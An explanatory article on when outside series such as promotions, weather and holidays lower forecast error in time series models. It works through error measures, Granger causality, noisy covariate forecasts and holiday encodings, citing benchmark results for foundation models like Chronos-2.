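# External covariates in forecasting: which outside series help in energy, demand, economic and demographic data

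## What a covariate is and how its value is measured

A time series is a set of measurements at regular intervals, such as a shop's daily sales, a region's hourly electricity demand or a country's annual births. The simplest forecasts use only the series' own past. Forecasters often add a second series from outside, called a covariate, such as temperature, a holiday calendar or an economic indicator, because it may contain information that the first series lacks.

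A drugstore that needs to forecast its daily sales for the next seven weeks can learn the weekly pattern and the Christmas rush from its past sales, but not that a promotion starts a week from Monday. The German chain Rossmann released the daily sales of 1,115 shops for a public forecasting competition in 2015. *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) uses these data for one of the 100 tasks in its benchmark, a fixed set of problems for comparing models. *t0* (Meyer, Sole and colleagues, 2026) reports two runs of its model t0-alpha on this task, the first with only the sales history and the second with planned promotions, holidays and opening days added. The forecast error was 43% lower in the second run. Promotions probably do not account for the whole reduction, because the second run also included opening days, and a closed shop sells nothing.

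### Known-future, past-only and static covariates

In this example, daily sales are the target series, which the forecaster wants to predict. The horizon, or how far ahead the forecast reaches, is 48 days. A univariate forecast uses only past sales. The covariates help predict the target, but the model does not have to predict them.

Covariates differ in when the forecaster knows their values. A promotion plan or a holiday calendar is a known-future covariate, because its values for the whole horizon are available on the day of the forecast. The number of customers who walked in is a past-only covariate, because next Tuesday's count becomes available only with next Tuesday's sales. Static covariates, such as a shop's format or region, do not change over time. They are useful mainly in a model that covers many shops, where they can help explain differences between shops, because a constant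 cannot explain changes in a single shop's sales. The Rossmann task has one past-only, five known-future and ten static covariates.

If the history ends on day T and the horizon is H days, the model may use the target and past-only covariates up to day T and known-future covariates up to day T + H. Any other data counts as information from the future.

A covariate's type can depend on the forecast horizon. A firm that sets its advertising budget one month ahead can use the budget as a known-future covariate in a one-month forecast. In a six-month forecast, the budget is known only for the first month.

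### Two meanings of "exogenous"

Many forecasters call covariates exogenous variables, a term that economists use more strictly. In an economic model, an exogenous variable takes its value from outside the model, while the model itself determines the value of an endogenous variable. Rainfall is exogenous to umbrella sales in this sense, because selling umbrellas doesn't change the weather. By contrast, in *Forecasting*, a long review of the field, Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020) apply the word to any variable that a forecasting system does not predict but includes because it adds value.

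A shop's own price can be useful for forecasting sales even when it depends on them. If the manager cuts prices whenever sales flag, an economist would call the price endogenous. But if the manager has already printed next month's price list, the forecaster can feed it to a model as a known-future covariate, and the forecast may well be good for as long as the manager keeps the same habit. The same model is a poor guide to what would happen if the manager cut prices in a good month. Low prices went together with weak demand in the data it was fitted to, so its estimate of the price effect mixes the customers' response to the price with the manager's response to weak sales.

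Advertising raises the same difficulty. *Causal models and predictors*, a textbook chapter on demand forecasting, fits a regression in which each extra dollar of advertising is associated with about $48.77 in extra sales. The chapter warns against using that number to plan a budget, because strong sales may be paying for the advertising. The number can still be used for forecasting, which requires the relation to persist but not to be causal.

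### Ex ante and ex post forecasts

An ex ante forecast uses only the information available when it is made, while an ex post forecast uses the covariate's actual later values. *Forecasting with regression*, a section of a textbook draft, says that ex post forecasts are not genuine forecasts, though they help in studying how a model behaves. The two can differ greatly when the covariate is weather, income or a competitor's price, but not when it is a public holiday or a day of the week, because the calendar is known in advance.

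An ex post test, which uses the measured values of a covariate, overstates how much the covariate helps in a real forecast. Suppose an ice-cream kiosk's sales equal a constant, plus 20 portions for each degree of temperature, plus a random remainder. In the ex post test, the remainder is the only error. In a real forecast, the owner has to use a weather forecast instead of the measured temperature. If the weather forecast is 3 degrees off, it adds an error of 60 portions that the ex post test leaves out. Weather forecasts are also less accurate further ahead, so the gap between the ex post error and the real forecast error tends to widen as the horizon grows.

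An ex post result should therefore be read as near the upper limit of the gain. If a model does well ex post but badly ex ante, the covariate forecasts are at fault, whereas if it does badly in both, the problem is the model itself. According to the university lecture slides *Dynamic regression models*, prediction intervals from the standard regression method are too narrow because they ignore the uncertainty in forecasting the covariates.

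A forecaster can avoid this difficulty by using only old values of the covariate. To forecast sales three months ahead, for example, they can relate each month's sales to the covariate three months earlier, so that every value the model needs is already available on the day of the forecast. Past-only covariates usually enter a regression this way, but the method works only if the covariate moves far enough ahead of the series being forecast.

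### How models take covariates in

The oldest of the common methods is regression with autocorrelated errors. Its equation is

yₜ = β₀ + β₁x₁ₜ + β₂x₂ₜ + … + βₖxₖₜ + ηₜ

Here yₜ is the target at time t, the x terms are k covariates, and each β gives the effect of one covariate with the others held fixed. The last term, ηₜ, is whatever the covariates leave unexplained. In ordinary regression this remainder is pure noise. In most time series it is not, because a shop that sold more than expected yesterday will probably do so again today. The method therefore gives the remainder a model of its own, in the simplest case

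ηₜ = φηₜ₋₁ + εₜ

where φ sets how much of yesterday's surprise carries over and εₜ is fresh noise. More elaborate versions, known as ARIMA errors, use several past values and past shocks. Leaving this step out does real harm: the estimates of β get less precise, and the usual significance tests make useless covariates look important.

*Dynamic regression models* applies the method to an insurer's monthly quotations and its television advertising. The fitted equation has a coefficient of 1.26 on the current month's advertising and 0.16 on the previous month's, so nearly all of the effect comes in the same month. The method also assumes that the covariate affects the target but the target does not affect the covariate. This assumption fails when price is used to forecast sales and a manager sets prices based on last week's sales.

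To use boosted trees, the forecaster turns the series into a table with one row per shop and day. The columns hold past sales (yesterday's, last week's), calendar features, covariates such as a promotion plan, and the sales to predict. The program then builds hundreds of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The forecaster doesn't have to specify that a promotion works better on a Saturday than on a Tuesday, because the trees can find such combinations if the table has enough examples.

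Both methods need fitting to each new dataset. Developers train a time series foundation model once, on a very large number of series, and it then forecasts new ones without refitting. *Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2025) describes how one such model, from Amazon, handles covariates. The user passes in the target and its covariates as a group. The input includes values over the forecast horizon for known-future covariates and leaves those places blank for the target and past-only covariates. The network alternates between combining information along each series and combining it across the group at each moment. Its parameters stay fixed, but if sales rose with every promotion in the supplied history, the forecast rises with the next one.

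Nearly all large public collections of time series lack covariates, so the developers trained the model's ability to use them entirely on artificial data, in which random rules linked one series to another. This ability carries over at least partly to real shops. In a later version of the work, Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2026, *Chronos-2*) gave the model a promotion schedule with no breaks, which had never occurred in the shop's history. The forecast rose and its uncertainty band became much wider, which is sensible given the lack of precedent.

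### Measuring the error

The simplest measure of forecast error is the mean absolute error, the average distance between forecast and outcome. It is unsuitable for comparing forecasts for a kiosk and a supermarket, because their errors differ in size with their sales. The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) corrects for this by dividing the forecast's mean absolute error by that of a seasonal naive forecast over the historical data. A seasonal naive forecast repeats the value from one season earlier, which for daily sales is usually the same weekday of the previous week.

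In an invented example, a shop's seasonal naive forecast missed by an average of 20 units a day over the past year. The shop now forecasts three days, with a promotion on the second.

| | Day 1 | Day 2 (promotion) | Day 3 | Mean absolute error | MASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual sales | 100 | 150 | 110 | | |
| Seasonal naive forecast | 90 | 100 | 110 | 20 | 1.0 |
| Model without the plan | 104 | 110 | 106 | 16 | 0.8 |
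| Same model with the plan | 106 | 136 | 106 | 8 | 0.4 |

The skill score is the percentage by which a model's error is lower than that of the seasonal naive forecast. Without the plan it is 1 − 16/20, or 20%. With the plan it is 1 − 8/20, or 60%. The plan raises skill by 40 percentage points and halves the model's error. Published results use both measures, and a reader who confuses them can badly misjudge the size of a gain.

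Shchur and colleagues combine results from many tasks by dividing the model's error by the baseline's on each task and taking the geometric mean of the ratios, so that halving the error on one task and doubling it on another cancel out. They also cap extreme ratios.

A shop that decides how much to stock needs more than a single number. It may want the level that demand will stay below nine times in ten, which is the 0.9 quantile. Quantile loss scores such forecasts. For a quantile level q, an outcome y and a forecast ŷ, the loss is

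2 × max{ q(y − ŷ), (1 − q)(ŷ − y) }

If the 0.9 quantile forecast is 140 and sales come to 150, the loss is 2 × 0.9 × 10 = 18. If sales come to 130, it is 2 × 0.1 × 10 = 2. A forecast that is too low is penalized nine times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount, which pushes the forecast up to a level that demand rarely exceeds. At q = 0.5, the loss equals the ordinary absolute error. Scaled quantile loss covers nine levels, from 0.1 to 0.9, and divides by the same historical error as MASE. The 43% figure for the drugstores is a reduction in scaled quantile loss.

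### Why the same model should run twice

The last two rows of the table form an ablation, a comparison of the same model with and without an input. Comparing a model that accepts covariates with a different model that does not can be very misleading. On the 100 tasks of fev-bench, CatBoost, a boosted-tree program that can take covariates, has a skill score of 23.0%, while TiRex, a foundation model that ignores them, has 42.6%. The two programs also differ in design and training data, and these differences outweigh whatever the covariates contribute, so the gap of about 20 points does not measure the effect of covariates.

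The advertising example has the same weakness in milder form, because it compares two forecasts that differ in both input and method. *Causal models and predictors* reports a mean absolute error of 1,954 for the regression on advertising and 4,810 for exponential smoothing, a univariate method that averages past sales with more weight on recent ones. Advertising is still very likely the main reason for the lower error, since its correlation with sales in the same month is 0.87. The chapter also includes one proper ablation, in which adding indicators for the months to the same regression raised its error to 2,590.

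Shchur and colleagues ran two foundation models with and without covariates on the 42 tasks whose covariates change over time. The skill score of Chronos-2 rose from 40.9% to 47.0%, and that of TabPFN-TS, a model for tables adapted to time series, rose from 34.1% to 42.5%. For Chronos-2, this means an error about 10% lower, a much smaller reduction than the drugstores' 43%. The difference between the two models also shows that an ablation measures a covariate's value to the model tested, and a good covariate will look useless if that model handles covariates badly.

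A fair comparison also changes only the covariates between runs. When Ansari and colleagues compared two modes of Chronos-2 in 2025, the richer mode added the covariates but also let the model draw on other target series in the same batch, which may explain part of the gain. Meyer and colleagues removed only the covariates, and confirmed that the two runs were identical on the 58 tasks that had none. Even this design has the ex post problem if the "known" future values are measurements that nobody had at the time of the forecast.

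On the 30 tasks with known-future covariates, average skill rose from 36.7% to 43.0%, but 11 of the 30 forecasts got worse, one of them by 15%.

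## When an outside series lowers forecast error

A covariate reliably lowers forecast error only when four conditions hold. It must contain information that the target's own past lacks. Its values over the forecast horizon must be known or forecast well. There must be enough data to estimate how the covariate and the target are related, and that relationship must last through the forecast period.

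### Information that the target's own past lacks

The economist Clive Granger gave this condition its standard form. Granger (1969), in *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods*, compared two forecasts of a series X. One uses all the information in the universe up to the present, and the other uses all of it except the past of a series Y. If the forecast that includes Y has the smaller error variance, then Y "causes" X in Granger's sense. Since nobody can collect all the information in the universe, Granger also gave a version for a chosen set of series. If the set contains only X and Y, then Y causes X when

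σ²(X | past X) > σ²(X | past X, past Y)

Each side is the error variance of the best possible forecast given the information after the bar. The left side is for a univariate forecast, and the right side is for one that also uses the past values of one covariate. The definition is therefore an ideal ablation, since it compares the best possible forecasts with and without the covariate.

Granger causality is a weak sense of "cause". If a third series drives both X and Y but reaches Y sooner, Y will help to predict X without having any effect on it. Granger called this spurious causality, and it can disappear once the forecaster adds the third series. How much a spurious cause helps therefore depends on which other series the model already has. The definition also implies that no covariate, however close its physical link to X, can improve the forecast if X is exactly predictable from its own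 past.

The interval between measurements matters too. Granger pointed out that if Y leads X by one period but the data are recorded only every other period, the two will seem to move at the same time. A covariate that leads sales by a week can therefore help forecast daily sales but add little to a forecast of monthly totals.

A covariate can correlate strongly with the target and still not lower forecast error. Suppose a city's temperature follows a yearly cycle with a standard deviation of 8 degrees, and weather causes departures from the seasonal normal with a standard deviation of 3 degrees. Street lights burn longer in winter, so suppose their electricity use falls by one unit for each degree the cycle rises, plus random variation with a standard deviation of 4 units. The correlation between temperature and street lighting is then −0.84. Yet temperature adds nothing to a model that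 already includes the yearly cycle, because lighting depends on the length of the night, which an unusually warm January day does not change.

A city's total electricity demand depends on the weather because of heating and cooling. A seasonal model already includes the average January and the average July, so temperature can add information only about departures from normal, such as next Tuesday being 5 degrees colder than usual for the time of year. To see whether a covariate might help, a forecaster can fit the univariate model first and then compare that model's errors with the covariate's departures from its own seasonal pattern.

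### The value of a known covariate

Let x be the part of the covariate that the calendar and the target's own past do not predict, such as the departure of temperature from normal. Let the part of the target that the univariate model leaves unexplained be

βx + ε

where β is the effect of one unit of x and ε is everything else. Both x and ε average zero, they are unrelated to each other, and their variances are σx² and σε². The mean squared error, the average of the squared forecast errors, is the convenient measure here because the variances of unrelated parts simply add up.

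Suppose the part of the target series that a forecast leaves unexplained is βx + ε, where x is the covariate and ε is independent noise, both with mean zero. Without x, the best guess for this part is zero, and the mean squared error is β²σx² + σε². If x and β are known, the error falls to σε². The covariate therefore lowers the mean squared error by β²σx², so even one with a strong effect helps little if it hardly varies.

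If demand rises by one unit for each degree above normal (β = 1), with σx = 3 and σε = 4, the mean squared error is 9 + 16 = 25 without temperature and 16 with it, a reduction of 36%. Its square root, the typical error, falls from 5 to 4, a reduction of 20%. Reductions in mean absolute error are comparable to the 20% figure.

### When the covariate is itself a forecast

Tomorrow's temperature is available today only as a forecast, x + u, where u is the forecast's error, with variance σu². Suppose that u is unrelated to x and ε, and that the forecaster estimated β from measured temperatures and keeps using it. The demand forecast is then β(x + u). Subtracting it from βx + ε leaves ε − βu, so the mean squared error is

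β²σu² + σε²

Using the covariate changes the forecast error variance from β²σx² + σε² to β²σu² + σε², where σx² is the variance of the covariate and σu² is the variance of the error in its predicted values. The covariate therefore lowers forecast error when σu² is smaller than σx² and raises it when σu² is larger. This threshold does not depend on the size of β, because a stronger effect increases both the possible gain and the possible harm.

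A forecaster who has kept an archive of past temperature forecasts can do better by fitting the model to those instead of to the measured temperatures. The coefficient then shrinks from β to βσx²/(σx² + σu²), and the mean squared error becomes

σε² + β²σx²σu²/(σx² + σu²)

The last term is always smaller than β²σx², so apart from the error added by estimating the coefficient, a forecast with a refitted covariate can't have a larger error than one without the covariate. In the worked example, where the error without temperature is 25, the two approaches compare as follows.

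| Standard deviation of the temperature forecast's error (σu) | Mean squared error with the old coefficient of 1 | Refitted coefficient | Mean squared error with the refitted coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 1.00 | 16 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.69 | 18.77 |
| 3 | 25 | 0.50 | 20.50 |
| 4 | 32 | 0.36 | 21.76 |
| 6 | 52 | 0.20 | 23.20 |

The assumption that u is unrelated to x fits a noisy thermometer better than a careful weather forecast. A careful forecaster who is unsure about tomorrow stays closer to the seasonal normal, which has the same effect as refitting. If the noisy forecast in the σu = 4 row is first multiplied by 0.36, the old coefficient of 1 also gives an error of 21.76. The added error in the second column comes from using extreme but unreliable forecasts without adjusting them.

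### Ashley's criterion for economic inputs

The same threshold appears in economics. In *On the usefulness of macroeconomic forecasts as inputs to forecasting models*, Ashley (1983) showed for several types of model that adding a covariate makes the forecast worse if the covariate's own forecast has a mean squared error larger than the covariate's variance. This variance is the mean squared error of always predicting the covariate's average, so a covariate fails the criterion when its forecast is worse than that constant.

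Ashley tested macroeconomic forecasts from a variety of sources and found that those more than a quarter or two ahead commonly failed to meet this standard, with a few notable exceptions. In one example, the commercially available forecasts of the covariate were so inaccurate that a univariate model seemed preferable.

Ashley left two explanations open. Forecasts of variables such as the growth of national product may be no better than the historical average, which would make those variables useless as covariates, or the mistake may be substituting the forecast directly for the true value. In the worked example with σu = 4, the temperature forecast fails the criterion because 16 is more than 9. The error without the forecast is 25. Adding the forecast with the old coefficient raises the error to 32, but adding it with a refitted coefficient lowers the error to 21.76. Failing Ashley's criterion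 is therefore a good reason not to plug in the forecast unadjusted, but it does not prove that the forecast contains no information.

A forecast with a short record can also fail by chance. *Testing for the usefulness of forecasts* (Lin, Chou and Chou, 2011) develops formal tests based on the criterion and applies them to six series from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a long-running US survey of economists.

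If nobody publishes a forecast of the covariate, having the model predict it and feeding the prediction back in as a known future value can't add information, since the prediction contains only what the model already had. Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *When Time Series Foundation Models Fail Under Cross-Channel Dependence* with five foundation models on three real tasks, and quantile loss rose in all 15 combinations. In the task that used the Rossmann shops, with the number of customers as the covariate, the scaled quantile loss of Chronos-2 rose from 0.459 to 0.507. The share of outcomes inside its 80% prediction interval fell from 76.5% to 37.4%, because the second run treated a single guess at the customer count as certain. When Choi and colleagues instead ran the model on 100 possible paths of the customer count and pooled the results, the loss fell to 0.469 and the share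 rose to 73.9%.

### Adding noise to the covariates in load forecasting

Kaljevic, Arzola and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Load Forecasting Under Covariate Uncertainty*, measured how quickly the benefit disappears on real data. They forecast the next day's hourly electricity load, the demand on a grid, for three five-year datasets and kept the last year for testing. Chronos-2 always received past load and past covariates. For the day ahead, it received either no covariate values, the exact values, or the exact values plus random noise.

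For each covariate, noise level 1 equals the standard deviation of the errors from an ARIMA model fitted to that covariate's own history, and level 5 is five times as large. The table gives the mean absolute error of Chronos-2 without further training on the data.

| Dataset and its covariates | No future covariates | Exact values | Noise level 0.5 | Noise level 1 | Noise level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
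| North American utility: temperature | 66.08 | 52.80 | 55.59 | 59.67 | 125.05 |
| California: temperature in five regions, solar and wind generation | 604.26 | 550.00 | 618.49 | 732.78 | 1,266.90 |
| New England: temperature, dew point, operator's demand forecast | 496.55 | 266.25 | 303.12 | 379.80 | 1,207.72 |

The utility data provide the clearest test because temperature is the only covariate apart from the calendar. Exact temperatures lowered the error by 20%. About half of this gain remained at noise level 1, but at level 5 the error was 89% higher than with no future temperatures. *Exogenous Dropout* (2026), a paper on forecasting with corrupted covariates, calls the accuracy that a model reaches without covariates the "endogenous floor" and proposes judging models by whether bad inputs push their accuracy well below it. By that standard, Chronos-2 did well on the utility data up to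 level 1 and very badly at level 5.

In California, covariates became harmful at a much lower noise level. Exact covariates lowered the error by only 9% compared with using none, while noise at level 0.5 made it 2% higher and noise at level 1 made it 21% higher. The covariates had less benefit to lose, and each of the seven added its own noise, but the experiment does not separate these causes. Fine-tuning, which means training the model further on the data in question, made Chronos-2 more robust. The fine-tuned version had an error of 567.35 without future covariates, 522.97 with them at noise level 0.5, and 589.63 at level 1, which is 4% higher than without them.

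The New England figures look far better, but they need the most caution because one of the covariates is the grid operator's forecast of the next day's demand, which is already a forecast of the target. Kaljevic and colleagues added no noise to this covariate at any level. The 46% reduction in error with exact values therefore can't be credited to the weather alone, and the 24% reduction that remained at level 1 overstates how well the model copes with poor inputs. At level 5 the error more than doubled, even though the demand forecast still had no added noise.

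The derivation roughly fits these results. With a fixed coefficient, the squared error that noise adds should grow with the square of the noise level, in the ratio 1 : 4 : 100 for levels 0.5, 1 and 5. Squaring the utility's mean absolute errors, as a crude substitute, gives about 1 : 2.6 : 42. The error grew more slowly than the formula predicts, but still enough that including the covariate made the forecast worse.

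Kaljevic and colleagues added noise only when the models made their forecasts, so the past temperatures that Chronos-2 received were exact. The experiment therefore corresponds to the old coefficient, and a model fitted to archived weather forecasts would probably lose less accuracy. They acknowledge that their noise is simpler than real forecast errors. It is independent from one hour to the next, whereas a weather forecast may be too warm for a whole afternoon.

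The choice of model also made a large difference. TimesNet, a neural network that Kaljevic and colleagues trained separately on each dataset, had an error of 571.97 in California with future covariates at noise level 1, compared with 698.20 without them.

Choi and colleagues tested both the old-coefficient and the refitted case on artificial data. As an extreme kind of noise, they replaced the covariate with an unrelated series that had similar statistical properties. The errors below are again mean absolute errors. The vector autoregression is a standard statistical model in which each series depends on past values of all the series.

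| Model | No covariate | Clean covariate | Unrelated future after a clean history | Unrelated history and future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 0.802 | 0.589 | 1.259 | 0.800 |
| CITRAS-FM, another foundation model | 0.802 | 0.694 | 0.865 | 0.801 |
| Vector autoregression | 0.824 | 0.609 | 1.206 | 0.829 |

When the covariate's history was also unrelated to the target, it showed that the covariate was useless, and the error returned almost exactly to its level without a covariate. When the history was clean, it gave no sign of the problem, and the error rose by more than half. The statistical model's error rose nearly as much as that of Chronos-2, so the problem is not limited to neural networks. CITRAS-FM's error rose least, but the clean covariate had also helped it least.

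### The cost of estimating the relation

The formulas so far take β as known. In practice a forecaster estimates it from a limited history, and the estimation error adds to the forecast error. In ordinary regression, estimating k coefficients for useless covariates from n observations multiplies the mean squared error by roughly 1 + k/n, as long as n is much larger than k. Ten useless covariates raise it by about 1% with three years of daily data. With four years of monthly data they raise it by at least 21%, since the approximation understates the increase in so small a sample.

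Adding a covariate to an ordinary regression never makes the historical fit worse, so the fit can't show whether the covariate lowers forecast error. This is a problem for the usual way of applying Granger's definition of causality. *Granger Causality*, a later paper on the concept, describes how econometricians drop some series from a model and test whether the fit for the others suffers. But a forecaster needs to know whether including a series lowers the error on data the model has not yet seen.

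Even a covariate with a real effect may not be worth its cost. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2018), in *Selecting a Model for Forecasting*, worked out the break-even point by comparing a regression on two covariates with a regression on only one of them. With T observations, their mean squared errors one step ahead are

σε²(1 + 3/T) and σν²(1 + 2/T)

Leaving out a covariate means estimating one fewer coefficient, but it raises the remainder variance to σν² because the remainder then includes the covariate's effect. A covariate's noncentrality is roughly the t-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) it would have on average. Including the covariate lowers forecast error when its noncentrality is above about 1. For a covariate unrelated to the others, the squared noncentrality is nβ²σx²/σε², where n is the number of observations, β is the covariate's coefficient, σx² is its variance,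 and σε² is the remainder variance with the covariate included.

In the worked example this is 9n/16, which exceeds 1 once there are two observations. If demand rose by only 0.1 units per degree, the value would be 0.09n/16, and exceeding 1 would take about 178 observations, which is six months of daily data or nearly 15 years of monthly data.

Forecasters don't know the true noncentrality, so they have to rely on a test. Castle and colleagues argue that the usual 5% significance level is too strict, and that a level of about 16%, or a t-statistic of about 1.4, is better. The choice makes little difference for a single covariate. With 50 observations, a 5% test changes the mean squared error relative to always including the covariate, lowering it by 1.8% if the covariate is useless and raising it by up to about 3% if it is moderately useful.

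Foundation models need no fitting, but useless inputs can still make them less accurate. When Choi and colleagues added irrelevant series to artificial data, the error of the foundation model TiRex-2 rose with the first one, and the errors of Chronos-2 and t0 rose once there were many. Chronos-2's error even rose steadily as they added exact copies of a useful covariate. The irrelevant series and the copies hardly affected TimesFM-3, another foundation model, so this loss of accuracy is avoidable.

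These models can also miss relations that a simple regression finds. In another of Choi and colleagues' tests, the target repeated the covariate exactly, eight steps later. A linear regression fitted to the same history predicted the target with an error of 0.001, while the errors of TimesFM-3, TiRex-2, t0 and CITRAS-FM stayed close to 0.80, their level without the covariate. Chronos-2 made good use of the covariate, but *Foundations without Fundamentals* (2026) found that on series of random noise, a past-only covariate that led the target left that model's error practically unchanged. Whether Chronos-2 can use a leading covariate probably depends on the kind of signal. When Choi and colleagues replaced the continuous copy with isolated events, it also responded only weakly to events well back in the history. If a foundation model gains nothing from a covariate, it is worth trying a plain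 regression before discarding the covariate.

### Relations that change

Even a well-estimated coefficient describes past data, so a covariate can raise forecast error if its effect later changes. Suppose the effect of temperature changes from β to β′ after the forecaster has fitted the model, for example because many households have insulated their homes. With exact temperatures and the old coefficient, the mean squared error is (β′ − β)²σx² + σε². Without the covariate, it is β′²σx² + σε². For a positive β, including the covariate therefore raises the error once β′ falls below half of β. In the worked example, if the effect drops from 1 to 0.6, the error is 17.44 with temperature and 19.24 without it. If it drops to 0.4, the error is 19.24 with temperature and 17.44 without it.

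Accurate covariate values do not prevent errors caused by a change in the relation between the covariate and the series being forecast. An unstable relation is one possible reason exchange-rate models have forecast poorly even when given the actual future values of their inputs.

A covariate can also jump to a new level while its relation to the target stays the same. Castle and colleagues studied a jump that comes just after the forecast is made. If the covariate's future value is known, the regression passes the jump on to the target correctly. If it is not, the jump accounts for most of the error, and including the covariate makes little difference. The journal version of *Selecting a Model for Forecasting* confirms that the break-even noncentrality of about 1 still applies under such breaks.

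An irrelevant covariate can do more damage to a forecast when it jumps. Suppose one gets an estimated coefficient of 0.1 by chance. Changes of a few units shift the forecast by only a few tenths, but a jump of 40 units moves it by 4, even though nothing has happened to the target. In simulations for *Selecting a Model for Forecasting* where only irrelevant covariates jumped, a forecast from the target's own past was almost always the better choice.

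## Holidays and the calendar in series that count people's activity

Many series count people's activity, such as restaurant visits, metro journeys, ride-hailing trips, arrivals at a hospital's emergency department and views of a web page. The calendar is the natural first covariate for these series because offices, schools and shops open and close by it, which affects when people travel, eat out or get hurt. It is also a known-future covariate, with small exceptions. Some countries end Ramadan only when someone has sighted the new moon, which can move the Eid holiday by a day, and governments occasionally add a one-off holiday at short notice.

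### How a holiday differs from a season

Seasonality is a pattern that repeats at a fixed interval, such as every week or every year, and a univariate model can learn it from the target's past. A holiday effect is a departure from that pattern on particular dates, and the interval between those dates often varies. Easter Sunday falls anywhere from 22 March to 25 April and Lunar New Year from late January to about 20 February, while Ramadan starts about 11 days earlier each year. Holidays with a fixed date fall on different weekdays from year to year. *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models* (2024) notes that Good Friday has much the same effect on electricity demand every year, but the effect of New Year's Day depends on the weekday.

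A holiday that falls on a weekend may have no effect. Erkamp, van Dalen and de Vries (2021), in *Predicting emergency department visits in a large teaching hospital*, fitted a regression to daily arrivals at a Dutch hospital. A public holiday lowered arrivals by about 14 patients on most days and by 23 on a Monday, but the estimated effect on a Sunday was zero, presumably because most people were off work anyway.

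Their estimates show how a seasonal forecast fails when a holiday changes date, as Easter Monday did from 2 April in 2018 to 22 April in 2019. There are 101.5 patients on an ordinary Monday and 78.0 on a holiday Monday. The table leaves out random variation and the slow upward trend.

| Monday in 2019 | Expected arrivals | Forecast repeating the Monday 52 weeks earlier | Forecast repeating the previous Monday | Forecast with a holiday indicator |
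|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 April | 101.5 | 78.0 | 101.5 | 101.5 |
| 22 April (Easter Monday) | 78.0 | 101.5 | 101.5 | 78.0 |
| 29 April | 101.5 | 101.5 | 78.0 | 101.5 |

Both seasonal forecasts are off by 23.5 patients twice, once when they miss the holiday and once when they predict one where there is none. Averaging over more years doesn't solve the problem, because the average of 2017 and 2018 has half-sized dips on 1 and 15 April and none on 22 April.

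Lunar New Year caused much larger errors in a case study by Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents*. They forecast daily ticket sales on one Chinese air route, where sales collapsed during the nine-day holiday in February 2026. The foundation model TimesFM had no holiday input, so its forecast stayed near the earlier level of sales and was off by 263% on average. Prophet, an open-source forecasting program, had the holiday dates but applied a fairly uniform effect that was too small, and was off by 156%. A language-model agent revised the TimesFM forecast using the same days of the lunar calendar in earlier years, which reduced the error to 33%. Low sales inflate percentage errors, but the agent's forecast also had a mean absolute error 88% lower than TimesFM's. The result illustrates the problem but is limited evidence of how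 much a holiday covariate helps, because the three methods differ in more than their inputs and the study covers one holiday on one route.

### Encoding a holiday

The simplest encoding is an indicator, a column that equals 1 on holidays and 0 on other days. Prophet gives each holiday its own indicator and effect. *Prophet as a Reproducible Forecasting Framework* (2026) writes the holiday part of the forecast as

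h(t) = Σᵢ κᵢ · 1(t ∈ Dᵢ)

where Dᵢ is the list of dates for holiday i and κᵢ is its effect. The list has to include future dates, since a holiday missing from it drops out of the forecast, as *Mobility-based Traffic Forecasting in a Multimodal Transport System* (2024) points out.

Holidays also affect the days around them. In *Weather information improves a predictive model of emergency department arrivals*, Burlotos, Stenson and colleagues (2025) found that arrivals at a Boston hospital were 14.2% lower on a holiday and 6.1% higher the day after, so they gave each day its own indicator. When a holiday fell on a weekend, they flagged both the official date and the Friday or Monday when employers observed it. *Forecasting emergency department visits in the reference hospital of the Balearic Islands*, by Crisafulli, del Río Mangada and colleagues (2026), used five columns to mark which days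 in the five-day period around the target date were holidays. *Identifying the effect of public holidays on daily demand for gas* (2018) estimated the length of the window around a holiday instead of fixing it.

School vacations need their own variables because they last for weeks and their effect can change during that time. Erkamp and colleagues split the summer vacation into three two-week blocks and found that arrivals were 13%, 19% and 8% below the baseline.

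The hardest choice is how many holidays to group together. For restaurant sales in Germany, *Benchmarking Time Series Forecasting Models* (2025) uses a separate indicator for each holiday, including Easter Monday and Whit Monday. This allows each holiday its own effect but leaves very few cases from which to estimate it. In a 2018 contest to forecast visits to 821 Japanese restaurants, the test period included Golden Week, a cluster of spring holidays that had occurred only once in the 478 days of history. Bojer and Meldgaard (2020), in *Learnings from Kaggle's Forecasting Competitions*, describe recoding holidays as Saturdays, and the days before and after them as Fridays and Mondays, so that the model can estimate their effects from dozens of ordinary weekends.

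Kreusel, Beichter and colleagues tested this kind of grouping in *On the Encoding of Calendar Features in Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models* (2026). They gave four foundation models the same calendar in seven encodings and forecast the next 24 hours, every day for a year, on nine datasets. Three of the encodings had a holiday flag. The other four replaced the calendar with averages of the target, so the value for 3 p.m. on a Tuesday was the average of past Tuesdays at 3 p.m. The table gives the MASE for New York subway ridership on the holidays of 2025.

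| Encoding | Chronos-2 | TabPFN-TS-3 | TimesFM-3 | TiRex-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No covariates | 3.26 | 4.87 | 2.85 | 2.53 |
| Holiday flag, with hour and weekday as positions on a cycle | 2.70 | 2.69 | 2.01 | 2.79 |
| Averages, with holidays counted as Sundays | 2.16 | 2.46 | 1.60 | 2.65 |
| Averages, with holidays as an eighth weekday | 2.23 | 2.52 | 1.85 | 2.71 |
| Averages for each pair of weekday and holiday status | 2.76 | 3.53 | 2.43 | 3.43 |
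| Two covariates: weekday averages and holiday averages | 2.09 | 3.02 | 1.47 | 3.65 |

Among the four encodings that use averages, the one that splits holidays by weekday was the worst for three of the models. The history given to the models covered 8,192 hours, or about 49 weeks, so it did not include the same holiday a year earlier, and an average for "holidays on a Thursday" used one or two days at most. Counting holidays as Sundays is crude, but it uses every Sunday in the history. No encoding in the table helped TiRex-2.

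The encoding that gives the lowest error on holidays can raise the error over the whole year. Holidays made up only about 4% of the subway's test days. With two separate covariates, TimesFM-3 had its lowest holiday error, but its MASE rose from 0.55 to 0.64 on other days and from 0.63 to 0.67 over the year. The holiday flag helped less on holidays but did not raise the error on other days, and it lowered the yearly MASE to 0.60. The two covariates therefore suit an operator who mainly needs the right number of trains on Thanksgiving, while the flag is better for one who is judged on the yearly average.

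### Tests on public transport and ride-hailing

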